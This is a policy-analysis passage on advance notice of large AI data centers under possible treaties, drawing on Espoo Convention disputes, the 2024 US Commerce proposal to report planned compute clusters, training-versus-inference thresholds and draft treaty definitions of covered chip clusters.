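In 2004 Ukraine began building a deep-water shipping route through the Danube Delta, mostly along its border with Romania. Romania and the European Commission objected that nobody had assessed the environmental effects. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine and Romania resolve 20-year dispute over Danube-Black Sea canal* (2023), an inquiry commission began work on the dispute in January 2005.

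The commission gave its opinion in the summer of 2006, about 18 months later, although the convention allows no more than four months. It concluded unanimously that the canal would have significant adverse effects across the border. *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006), from the international commission for protecting the Danube (ICPDR), reports that a Ukrainian dredger nevertheless returned on 4 November and started clearing parts of the channel that had filled with silt since 2004.

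The parties took up the case in Bucharest in May 2008. According to Mediafax's *Espoo Convention*, they issued a warning that would take effect that October unless Ukraine stopped the works. The Implementation Committee interpreted the effects test broadly in its findings, which UNECE published with the meeting's decisions. Even a low likelihood of significant harm required notice, so a host state could withhold notice only if it could exclude such harm.

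In September 2009 the committee found that Ukraine was still not complying with the convention on either phase of the canal. Romania told the Council of Europe (2012) that Ukraine had kept extending a dam at the channel's mouth until it reached the length planned for the second phase. Romania could not tell whether the dredging had also exceeded the depths set for the first phase. It had sent the committee Ukrainian media reports of the work.

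The warning was still in effect in December 2020, according to the Ukrainian legal group Environment-People-Law. Ukraine's environment minister announced a settlement of the 19-year dispute only in December 2023, as The Kyiv Independent's *Minister* (2023) reports.

The inquiry answered the scientific question, but it had no power to stop the dredging. The delay would matter even more for a data center, because an 18-month inquiry into a site built as fast as Horinger, which took 20 months, would finish shortly before the site opened. Other states would also have the trouble Romania had with the channel's depth, since they could see a second building from space but not whether the first held more chips than its owner had declared.

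### Hinkley Point C

In March 2013 the UK approved Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station on the coast of southwest England, without notifying its neighbors under the convention. It had concluded that the plant was unlikely to cause significant harm abroad. In 2016 the convention's Implementation Committee found the UK in non-compliance. According to a parliamentary question in Parallel Parliament's *Hinkley Point C Power Station* (2016), the committee found that the UK had failed to examine the possible effects of an accident on other countries. The minister, Andrea Leadsom, replied that the Meeting of the Parties still had to approve the committee's recommendations.

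The parties did not give that approval at their next meeting, in Minsk in June 2017. In a letter to Germany the following month, the UK government (2017) denied any breach in the original planning process but invited comments on the plant's possible effects abroad. The parties adopted a decision on the UK's compliance in February 2019, nearly six years after the plant was approved. They normally decide by consensus, but the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019) records that this decision needed a vote and passed with a three-quarters majority.

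Much of the disagreement is about what "likely" means when an accident is improbable but could be very severe. The UK could reasonably say that a major release of radiation was unlikely, while its neighbors could just as reasonably want notice of a small chance of one. An agreement that required notice only of data centers likely to endanger other states would cause similar arguments. Nobody can estimate that probability well for a particular site, and the host state would have an interest in a low estimate. States could settle a dispute about planned megawatts much more easily.

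The UK did notify Ireland about its next large nuclear project, Sizewell C on England's east coast, in July 2020, according to Wicklow County Council's *Decision on the Development Consent Application for the Sizewell C*. Ireland held a nationwide consultation, and the UK sent its final decision in July 2022. The procedure can therefore give a neighbor real lead time, in this case two years. The earlier dispute may have influenced the UK, though a single later project is limited evidence of that.

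### Which AI powers take part

The United Nations' treaty record for the *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* lists 45 parties, including the European Union, Britain, France, Germany and Canada. The United States and Russia signed in 1991 but never ratified. China, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates are outside the UNECE region and have not joined.

The two countries with the most AI computing therefore owe no notice under the convention. Canada doesn't owe the United States notice either, since the duty runs only between parties. The parties agreed in 2001 to open the convention to countries outside the region, but 25 years later this still depended on two ratifications. In the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026), the EU and its member states urged Britain and Armenia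 to ratify before the parties met in December.

Article 2(8) of the convention preserves national laws that protect commercial secrets and information important to national security. In the same statement, the EU invoked it to defend East Shield, Poland's program of works on its eastern border, while discussing the committee's findings on a Polish border barrier in the Białowieża Forest. Governments also treat AI data centers as strategic assets, so a similar clause in an AI agreement could exempt the sites that other states most want to know about. Negotiators could let a state withhold details such as the layout of security systems, but not a site's existence, location or planned power.

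### Adapting the procedure to AI

An AI agreement would have to change who receives the notice. Under the convention, a state notifies the states that its project may harm, which makes sense for smoke or polluted water. Distance matters much less for computing, and a large cluster in Texas may concern China more than Mexico. Each notice would therefore have to go to every party, probably through a secretariat. Some states would then want to disclose less, because more governments would read the notice.

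The link to public consultation is worth keeping in some form. The start of a consultation leaves a dated public record, so other states could show that a notice was late without obtaining a company's internal papers. Consultation also normally starts before the building permit is issued. But a government that approves data centers without consulting the public would never face a deadline, and one that wanted more time could postpone the consultation. According to Slaughter and May, several European countries are also introducing faster approval procedures for data centers, which would shorten the lead time. A rule for countries with very different planning laws could make notice due at the permit application or the start of public consultation, whichever came first.

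The convention's combination of a list and an effects test is harder to transfer to an AI agreement. The list makes most cases predictable, and the test is meant to catch harmful projects the drafters did not foresee. In practice, host states can use the test to argue that a listed project is harmless, and it covers unlisted projects only if they agree. An AI agreement could avoid both problems by requiring notice of every site above a numerical threshold, with no test of likely harm. Any party could also ask about a site that seemed to exceed the threshold if the host state had not given notice of it. Following the committee's reasoning on Bystroe, the host state would then have to give notice unless it could show within a few weeks that the planned capacity was below the threshold.

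## The US proposal of 2024 to report planned computing clusters

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report any large AI computing cluster they planned to acquire or develop within six months. A cluster is a group of machines linked so they can work on one task. The proposal never became a final rule, but it is the closest known domestic model of advance notice for AI computing. The reports would have gone only to the US government, so the proposal is evidence about how a state could collect from companies the information that a treaty would require it to share.

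### From the executive order to the proposed rule

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, on October 30, 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster (Federal Register, 2023). The reports had to cover each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. A separate duty applied to developers of the most powerful AI models.

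The order's interim threshold for clusters covered machines in a single data center with networking of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from companies to check that American industry can support national defense. On January 26, 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes this survey as a pilot. The proposed rule would have made the reporting regular.

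The proposal would also have made reporting automatic. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains that under the existing regulations, nobody had to report until BIS sent them a survey. BIS could therefore question only the companies it already knew about. An automatic duty would also have applied to builders unknown to BIS, which are the ones a notification rule most needs to reach.

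### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

The proposed text in the Federal Register (2024) would have applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster above the threshold. Companies would have had to email BIS on April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, listing their plans for the six months after each date.

BIS would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The company would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete response and seven days to clarify an answer. After its first notice, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. A treaty register could use similar confirmations to remove abandoned projects.

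Most of the topics BIS listed for its questions concerned AI models, including training plans and safety test results. BIS could have asked about clusters under a general topic on national security risks. But the list did not include a cluster's location or total computing power, although the executive order had required companies to report both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, recommended adding clusters as a separate topic. MIRI (2024) wanted BIS to ask about chip types and quantities, the dates of planned expansions, power supply upgrades and long-term electricity contracts. The answers about power could have revealed a project well before its chips arrived.

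The law firm Winston & Strawn doubted that the rule would have much force. Existing regulations set a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both for willfully failing to answer a survey, and the proposal added no new penalty. The fine is negligible compared with the price of tens of thousands of AI chips, although the risk of prison might worry an executive.

The Defense Production Act also requires the government to keep the reports confidential unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defense. If the United States joined a treaty on AI data centers, it would probably need a new legal basis to share such reports with other countries.

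### Foreign branches and subsidiaries

The duty to report depended mainly on the builder's nationality. It applied to US citizens, permanent residents, individuals in the United States and any entity organized under US law, "including foreign branches". A branch is legally part of the company that opens it, so an American company that built a cluster through a branch abroad would itself have been subject to the rule. Covering branches also suited the rule's purpose, because American companies' computing capacity abroad could matter to national defense.

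The proposal does not mention subsidiaries. The law firm Steptoe takes this to suggest that the rule did not cover them, while Winston & Strawn notes the omission without drawing a conclusion. Steptoe's reading fits the text better, because a foreign subsidiary is a separate company, normally organized under the host state's law, and matches no part of the definition. BIS could have replied that a parent company that pays for and controls a cluster is "developing" it. But the wording gave companies a good argument for not reporting, which they could have strengthened by using a subsidiary instead of a branch.

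The definition is also unclear about foreign companies operating in the United States. It includes "any person (individual) located in the United States". Both law firms read this as covering entities too, although "individual" suggests only human beings. A foreign company's American subsidiary would have had to report under either reading, because it is organized under US law.

### The threshold in chips and megawatts

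The proposal raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. Machines in several buildings could therefore have counted as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough.

BIS kept the speed threshold at 10^20 operations per second but clarified how to count operations. It excluded the doubling from sparsity and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Either ambiguity could have changed the count by a factor of two.

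BIS left a third factor of two unresolved. The proposal covered "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying how many bits represent each number. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.98 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. The number of chips needed to reach the threshold is:

chips = 10^20 / operations per second per chip

The table applies this to H100 and GB300 chips. The power figures use the same assumptions as the earlier 100 MW example, including a peak PUE of 1.4.

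| Chip and number format | Chips at the threshold | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 101,000 | 147 MW | 205 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 50,500 | 73 MW | 103 MW |
| GB300, 16-bit | 40,000 | 98 MW | 137 MW |
| GB300, 8-bit | 20,000 | 49 MW | 68 MW |

The words "theoretical maximum" support using the 8-bit speed, since it is higher and companies train models with 8-bit numbers. A company that trained only with 16-bit numbers could still have argued that its cluster's maximum "for AI training" was the lower, 16-bit speed.

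The choice of number format could have decided whether the rule covered one of the largest clusters of the time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites news reports that Elon Musk's company xAI had started a cluster in Memphis with up to 100,000 H100s. With 16-bit numbers, 100,000 H100s reach 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, about one percent below the threshold of 10^20. With 8-bit numbers, they reach almost twice the threshold. An agreement that uses computing speed would therefore have to name the number format. It would also have to update the threshold as chips get faster, because about 5,700 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips would reach 10^20 with 8-bit numbers, at a site of only 14 to 20 MW.

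BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, but it gave no separate figure for clusters. The number of clusters above the threshold would have grown quickly, since more than thirty sites were due to have 100,000 H100-equivalents each by the end of 2026, about twice the threshold at 8-bit speed. The number of companies reporting would have grown more slowly because some own several large sites.

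### How much warning six months gives

Because notices would have been due quarterly, the first notice of a planned event would have come three to six months ahead. A company planning to acquire a cluster on October 15 would have listed it in April, six months ahead, but one planning to do so on October 16 could have waited until the July notice, three months ahead. BIS could then have waited another month or more for answers to its questions.

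The proposal never defines when a company starts "developing" a cluster, so it is unclear which event the six months are counted back from. It describes a cluster as computing hardware, which suggests the arrival of the chips or the start of operation. But "developing" presumably means more than "acquiring", so it could include construction of the building.

If the event is the start of operation, the notice comes late. At a site that takes 12 months to build, it would arrive between the sixth and ninth months, when the building is normally already standing. At Huawei's Horinger site, it would have arrived 14 to 17 months into the 20 months of work. If the event is the start of construction, the notice would come before any work on the site. At Horinger, that would have been 23 to 26 months before start-up. A company that wanted to keep its plans private would interpret the event as the start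 of operation.

On that reading, the proposal resembles the IAEA's old 180-day rule, although the short notice mattered less because BIS was only collecting information, not preparing inspections. MIRI found the six-month window generally appropriate, but it was thinking mainly of training runs, which often take months, and it recommended that the interval between reports follow the typical length of a large run. Six months may be enough warning of a plan to train a model on existing chips, but it is too little for a new data center.

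Industry groups wanted fewer reports. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and communications companies, and SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, asked for one or two a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for one. BIS had estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. All three groups considered this too low. The Chamber pointed out that companies would need to involve many teams, including those that forecast customers' demand for computing.

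Less frequent reports would have weakened the rule unless BIS also lengthened the planning window. With two reports a year and a six-month window, a company could acquire some clusters with almost no warning. With one report a year and the same window, it could acquire a cluster eight months after its last report without having reported the plan. MIRI suggested closing such gaps by requiring prompt notice, for example within a week, when a company's plans changed unexpectedly. A treaty could avoid the problem by requiring one notice for each project at a fixed stage, with updates only when the plan changed. Companies would have less paperwork, and the lead time would not depend on when reports were due.

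### Comments on the threshold

CCIA and SIIA asked BIS for a consistent way to measure computing. They recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Those principles concern the total computation used to train a model rather than the maximum speed of a cluster, so adopting them might not have settled which number format to use.

The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology policy think tank, proposed thresholds based on performance instead of computing power, because a model trained with less computing power can be more dangerous than one trained with more. This is a reasonable objection to judging a finished model by computing power, but a planned cluster has no model to test. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported computing power as an interim measure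 that BIS would revise.

MIRI also accepted it as the best measure available, but warned that BIS might have to lower the thresholds. MIRI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a cluster could achieve the same training result two years later with an eighth of the computation. A state worried about what a cluster can produce would therefore lower the threshold over time.

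The threshold was arguably too high from the start. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) observes that it would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models. The proposal had a separate threshold for models of 10^26 total operations. A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 percent of capacity, would reach that total in about 29 days. A cluster a third as fast would take about 87 days. A company could therefore have trained a reportable model on a cluster too small to report. The proposal partly covered this gap because the company would still have had to report the training run. A treaty that applied only to data centers would not require that report.

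The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, wanted a registry of large clusters. Chaudhry (2024) proposed in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* that the registry use the executive order's original definition, with the lower networking speed of 100 Gbit/s, and that chip makers report large sales. The government could then check a builder's report against the chip makers' sales records. These records would usually arrive too late to serve as the first notice, but they could help expose a builder that had never given one.

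### After the order's revocation

The comment period closed on October 11, 2024. Winston & Strawn expected final rules in 2025. In mid-November 2024, AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as proposed. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The revocation ended the instruction to collect the information but did not in itself remove BIS's power to do so, which came from the Defense Production Act.

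*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the order showed that reporting based on computing power was administratively workable, but that nobody had tested its accuracy against companies trying to evade it. The claim that it was workable overstates the evidence, because the quarterly system never operated. The only trial was the January 2024 survey, which BIS sent to companies it had already identified.

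The United States does not appear to have replaced the proposal with another federal duty to report planned clusters. In July 2025 Trump signed the White House order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* to speed up federal permits for data centers. According to BillTrack50's summary of the order, a project can qualify if it adds more than 100 MW of electrical load or involves at least $500 million of investment. The government may learn about projects whose builders want this help, but the order does not require other builders to report their plans.

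The closest new reporting duty is part of an export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Shipments to qualifying users headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report them. Because a chip shipment triggers the report, notice may come only when much of the data center is already built. However, the exemption extends to users whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, so the rule expressly covers the foreign subsidiaries that the 2024 proposal left out.

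## Training clusters and inference data centers: whether a threshold can treat them differently

The US proposal of 2024 measured a cluster by its maximum speed for AI training, although the same machines could also run finished models. In training, chips make a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. Inference uses the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A treaty could set a lower threshold for training sites than for inference sites, for example 100 MW of facility power for training and 300 MW for inference. That would work only if other states could tell from the plans which kind of site a company was building, and if the site kept the same use after it opened.

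### The case for a higher inference threshold

Much of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the labs that develop the most advanced models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and the AI division of SpaceX used a combined 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on the sum of its median estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the capacity in operation worldwide at roughly 12 to 16 million, depending on how long buyers took to install their chips. The five developers therefore used about 38 to 51 percent of the total. Other companies and other parts of Google and Meta used the rest, partly for purposes such as choosing which advertisements to show.

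A single threshold for training clusters and inference data centers would produce notices about many sites that never train an advanced model. A higher threshold for inference data centers would spare companies that run ordinary services from giving notice, and inspectors could concentrate on the sites where new models are trained.

Tadepalli gives another reason to concentrate on research. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimated that AI itself caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50 percent, because Anthropic would also have had a strong incentive to give its researchers more computing for experiments. One version of the argument uses this model:

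software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling the computing used for research and development (R&D) while labor stays the same would raise progress by 37 percent. Tadepalli concludes that this favors rules on R&D computing. But "labor" here includes the work of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, and agents run on inference. So the same formula is also a reason to watch inference capacity, at least inside AI companies.

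A higher threshold for inference data centers would also reduce the reporting burden only modestly if the general threshold were already high. A general threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would cover only thirty-odd sites, and a notice is a short document. The burden would be a stronger argument for a separate inference threshold if the general threshold were 20 MW, because a single threshold at that level would cover many more ordinary data centers.

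### How AI companies divide their computing

OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing differently. Epoch AI bases its estimates for OpenAI on reported figures. The 2025 estimates for Anthropic come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the 2026 figure comes from Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

| Company and period | Research and training | Running models for customers |
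|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | More than half | Less than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 (spending) | More than half | Less than half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 (spending) | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third |

The two companies' figures are not fully comparable. Anthropic pays for the computing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to offer its models to their customers, while the OpenAI figures probably exclude similar computing at Microsoft. Epoch AI thinks that computing could be up to 25 percent as large as OpenAI's own capacity. All of it would be inference, so including it would raise the inference share for OpenAI's models in 2025 from about 50 percent to as much as 60 percent. Anthropic's split may also have changed since June. According to Epoch AI, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third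 quarter of 2026, more than its compute bill for the first half.

These figures combine research and training, and training a final model can be the smaller part. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to research and experiments. A rule for "training clusters" would have to specify whether it covered sites used only for experiments.

Research also uses more and more inference. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month. A company could truthfully describe a data center running such agents as an inference site, even if it used them only to develop the next model.

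Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, makes it even harder to distinguish training clusters from inference data centers. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can take much of the computing. A company could therefore generate them at a site classified as an inference data center and update the weights elsewhere.

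### Anthropic's forecasts of 2025

In *Build AI in America* (July 2025), Anthropic wrote that training would need enormous clusters in a few places, while a wide network of smaller sites near customers could handle inference. It expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028.

It is too early to say whether the forecast was right. If the largest site's IT power keeps doubling every ten months from its level in November 2026, it will pass 2 GW around September 2027 and 5 GW around October 2028. The forecast is in line with that trend, but it is less certain whether companies will use a whole site of that size for one training run, partly because they can also spread training over several sites.

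Anthropic also noted that many people expected inference to use at least as much computing as training. That was about right for OpenAI in 2025 but wrong for Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

If training sites reach gigawatt scale, they will exceed any plausible threshold, whatever their owners call them. Separate thresholds would matter only for sites of intermediate size, from 100 to 300 MW in the example above. These sites are also harder to classify, since they could plausibly serve customers, run experiments or train a smaller model.

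### How easily a site can change its use

Suppose a company plans a 290 MW site filled with GB300 chips and declares that it is for inference, so it owes no notice under the 300 MW threshold. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the site would reach about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If the company switched all the chips to training and achieved 40 percent of that speed, it could complete 10^26 operations, the US proposal's threshold for models, in about seven days.

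Switching a data center from inference to training might require only new software, if the network between its chips was fast enough. A treaty could require a new notice when a site's main use changed, but that notice would give almost no lead time. Satellite images would not show the switch, because it would require no construction.

Companies have commercial reasons to change how they use their chips. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX built data centers for its own models and now rents some of the capacity to others, including Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts a shortage of computing soon if trends continue, especially for agents' long tasks. A shortage would raise the price of inference and might lead a company to move chips from research to serving customers. It could move them back once prices fell.

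The company that files the plans may not know whether the data center will be used for training or inference. Cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A cloud company may start building before it has a tenant, and the tenant may do several kinds of work there.

One partial barrier to conversion is who controls the chips. Epoch AI points out that when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, the developer may be unable to move those chips to research. It estimates that such services accounted for roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's computing in 2025. But the cloud company could still give the chips to someone else or use them itself.

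### Limiting the network

The speed of the connections between chips is a better physical way to tell training clusters from inference data centers. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different data and must combine their corrections to the weights after every step. For a model with a trillion weights and two bytes per correction, the corrections total 2 terabytes. A 100 Gbit/s link would take 160 seconds to carry them, while a step often lasts only seconds. Inference mostly moves text in and out, which is far less data.

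Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose limiting the connections between groups of chips so that they can still serve text efficiently but can't efficiently join a larger training run. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but a very slow connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access, but not access to the code.

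A slow enough connection would also hinder reinforcement learning at a declared inference site. Suppose each of the 128 chips produces 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, at four bytes each, so that the group sends out about half a megabyte a second. If the connection were limited to that rate in both directions, a new copy of a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 23 days to arrive. With a limit ten times as high, to leave room for long inputs, it would still take more than two days, compared with 80 seconds over an unrestricted 100 Gbit/s link. The operator could shorten the delay by sending only a compressed set of changes.

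Inspectors can confirm such a limit only once the network equipment is installed, and they must keep checking it afterwards. The limit could help decide how closely to monitor a working site, but confirmation comes too late to decide whether the builder owes advance notice.

### Chips made for inference

A chip's name or marketing is not a reliable indicator of its use. Amazon's Trainium chips, despite their name, also run finished models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the Indiana campus used by Anthropic had about 700,000 second-generation Trainium chips, and the chip type alone is not enough to determine how much of their time went to training.

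Some chips are much less suitable for training. The American company Groq designed its first chip for inference and gave it about 230 megabytes of memory, compared with 80 gigabytes on an H100. Training must store several values for each weight, so it would need an impractical number of these chips. They could still generate the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning.

Companies design inference chips to be fast or cheap, and have no reason to stop a government from using them for something else. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies that developers would have to start work on early if an agreement were to rely on them. An order for existing inference chips is therefore useful evidence of a company's intentions, but it doesn't guarantee that the site won't be used in training.

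### Inference capacity as a concern in itself

Even a site that never trained a model could matter to other states. With enough inference capacity, a government or company could run large numbers of agents to search for weaknesses in foreign computer networks or speed up military research. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. Agents already account for most of the traffic from models in commercial use, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*.

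Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures the capacity to run agents by combining chip sales with an index of how well each chip performs this work. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips, as Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* explains. The capacity to run agents grew faster than 8-bit capacity, so an average H100-equivalent of capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

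A higher threshold for inference would add to this drift. If the training threshold were 100,000 H100-equivalents and the inference threshold were 300,000, an average site just under the inference threshold could do as much agent work as 530,000 H100-equivalents could have done a year earlier. States worried about agents would want the inference threshold to fall over time.

The case for two thresholds is stronger if a government cares only about the development of new models. But an inference site can still help with reinforcement learning or switch to training.

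### Two announced sites

In September 2025 Microsoft announced that its site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, would hold hundreds of thousands of NVIDIA chips on a single network and work as one supercomputer. It presented the site mainly as a place to train the most advanced models, but also mentioned inference. In March 2025 the chipmaker Cerebras announced a group of data centers for inference, including one in Oklahoma City where it planned to install more than 300 of its CS-3 computers.

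Training clusters and inference data centers differ most clearly in size. A cluster of 200,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips needs about 418 MW of IT power, using Epoch AI's figure of 2,090 watts per chip. Cerebras's CS-3 systems use about 23 kilowatts each, so 300 of them need about 7 MW. Cerebras would owe no notice for them under a 100 MW threshold, so it would not benefit from a higher threshold for inference.

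Microsoft also gave its Wisconsin building two floors so that racks could connect to those above and below them through shorter network cables, which reduces delays. Another state might notice the second floor in a building permit, but it would be weak evidence of a training cluster, because a company could also build two floors to save land.

Classifying the two sites by their distance from users would get them backwards. The training site is between Milwaukee and Chicago, close to millions of potential users, while the inference site is in a much smaller urban area. Distance adds little delay within a country. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip to a data center 4,000 kilometers away takes about 40 milliseconds. That delay can matter for a spoken conversation but hardly matters for an agent that works for an hour.

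The type of computer is also not enough to tell whether a data center is for training or inference. Cerebras introduced the CS-3 in 2024 as a machine for training very large models, and a year later chose the same machine for its inference sites.

### What others can check, and when

| Sign | When others can check it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Power density | Before construction, from cooling and electrical plans | That the site will hold AI chips. The same dense racks can do both kinds of work |
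| Location | Before construction | Little, except that a very remote site is less suited to services needing instant replies |
| Chip type | After installation, though orders can reveal it earlier | Which uses are efficient, and sometimes which are impractical |
| Networking between chips | After installation, though building plans may give hints | Whether the chips can train one large model together |
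| Swings in power draw | In operation | The likely kind of work, unless the operator hides it |

A GB300 rack with 72 chips draws about 154 kilowatts, based on the figures used earlier for a 100 MW site, and needs heavy liquid cooling whether it is used for training or inference. Networking is a better way to distinguish the two, and the US proposal's definition of a cluster included a connection speed of over 300 Gbit/s. But large models now often run on many chips at once, so an inference site may also have fast connections, especially inside each rack.

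In training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then wait for data at the same time, which makes power draw swing. Meta reported in 2024 that this could change a data center's power draw by tens of megawatts almost instantly. Inference serves many unrelated requests, so its total draw tends to follow customer demand more smoothly. But operators can even out the swings from training by using batteries or having waiting chips do pointless calculations.

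Scher and Thiergart think it is difficult to tell what a chip is doing from its power use if a well-resourced state is trying to deceive inspectors. It might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could first record the power use of known tasks. Baker and colleagues suggest instead using power meters to estimate how much computing took place, so that inspectors can check whether the declared work accounts for all of it. That would reveal undeclared work without identifying it, but the method still needs research.

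None of the signs available before construction separates the two uses reliably.

### Purpose as a field in the notice

A treaty should apply one threshold to every large AI site and require the notice to state the site's purpose. If the threshold depended on purpose, a company could avoid giving notice by stating a purpose that nobody could check until the chips were running. The company might also state its purpose truthfully and change it later.

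The field should ask for more than a one-word answer. A builder could give the expected shares for experiments, final training runs and inference, and name the main tenant if it had one. In the later notice that gives the chip type, it could add the largest number of chips connected at training speed. The builder would have to be allowed to answer "not yet known" at first, with an update due once it signed a tenant or ordered its chips.

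Inspectors could use the answers to decide which sites to visit first, while also visiting some inference sites at random. They could also compare the answers with company-wide figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their computing, and the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures. If a company's notices described 90 percent of its capacity as inference, but its company-wide figures showed only a third of its computing going to inference, inspectors would have good reason to ask questions, although the totals would not identify which site was mislabeled.

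Negotiators could still reduce the burden on inference sites after they open. A site could have fewer visits and shorter reports if inspectors had confirmed its network limit or found its chips unsuitable for training. It would lose that treatment if its owner removed the limit or replaced the chips.

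## Chip-count thresholds in draft AI treaties

A threshold of 100 MW would cover only large data centers. Some researchers have drafted treaties to stop the development of dangerous AI, and most of their thresholds are far lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a threshold that would cover any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which fit in two servers.

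Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China would lead it, and a new technical body would keep its records. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

### The 16-chip definition

The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of memory (the memory of 16 H100s). Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they work on tasks together. The definition uses operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, all of which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists as ways to measure computing resources.

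An owner could not escape the rule by leaving three eight-chip H100 servers in one building unconnected, because chips in the same place are counted together. The bandwidth test applies to servers in different places. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so the rule would not affect ordinary users. The US proposal of 2024 used 300 Gbit/s.

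A group of chips can reach the memory limit before the speed limit. NVIDIA's H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s would exceed the memory limit.

The draft also specifies how to account for number format, which the US proposal left open. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so an H100 scores almost the same at 8 bits as at 16. The threshold is therefore based on computing speed, although it sounds like a number of chips. By speed alone, seven GB300s or two Rubin chips would exceed it.

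### What other states would learn about a new site

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to move its covered clusters into facilities it had declared to the technical body. It would also have to send a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. A state that planned to move AI chips, at home or abroad, would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval.

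The draft does not require a state to announce that it is building a data center. The closest requirement is that a state must report any training run above 10^22 operations before it begins. An appendix describes possible steps toward the treaty. In one of them, the United States and China exchange confidential annual reports that include data center locations and capacities. The appendix does not say that these reports would cover planned sites, and a fast project could easily be started and finished between two reports.

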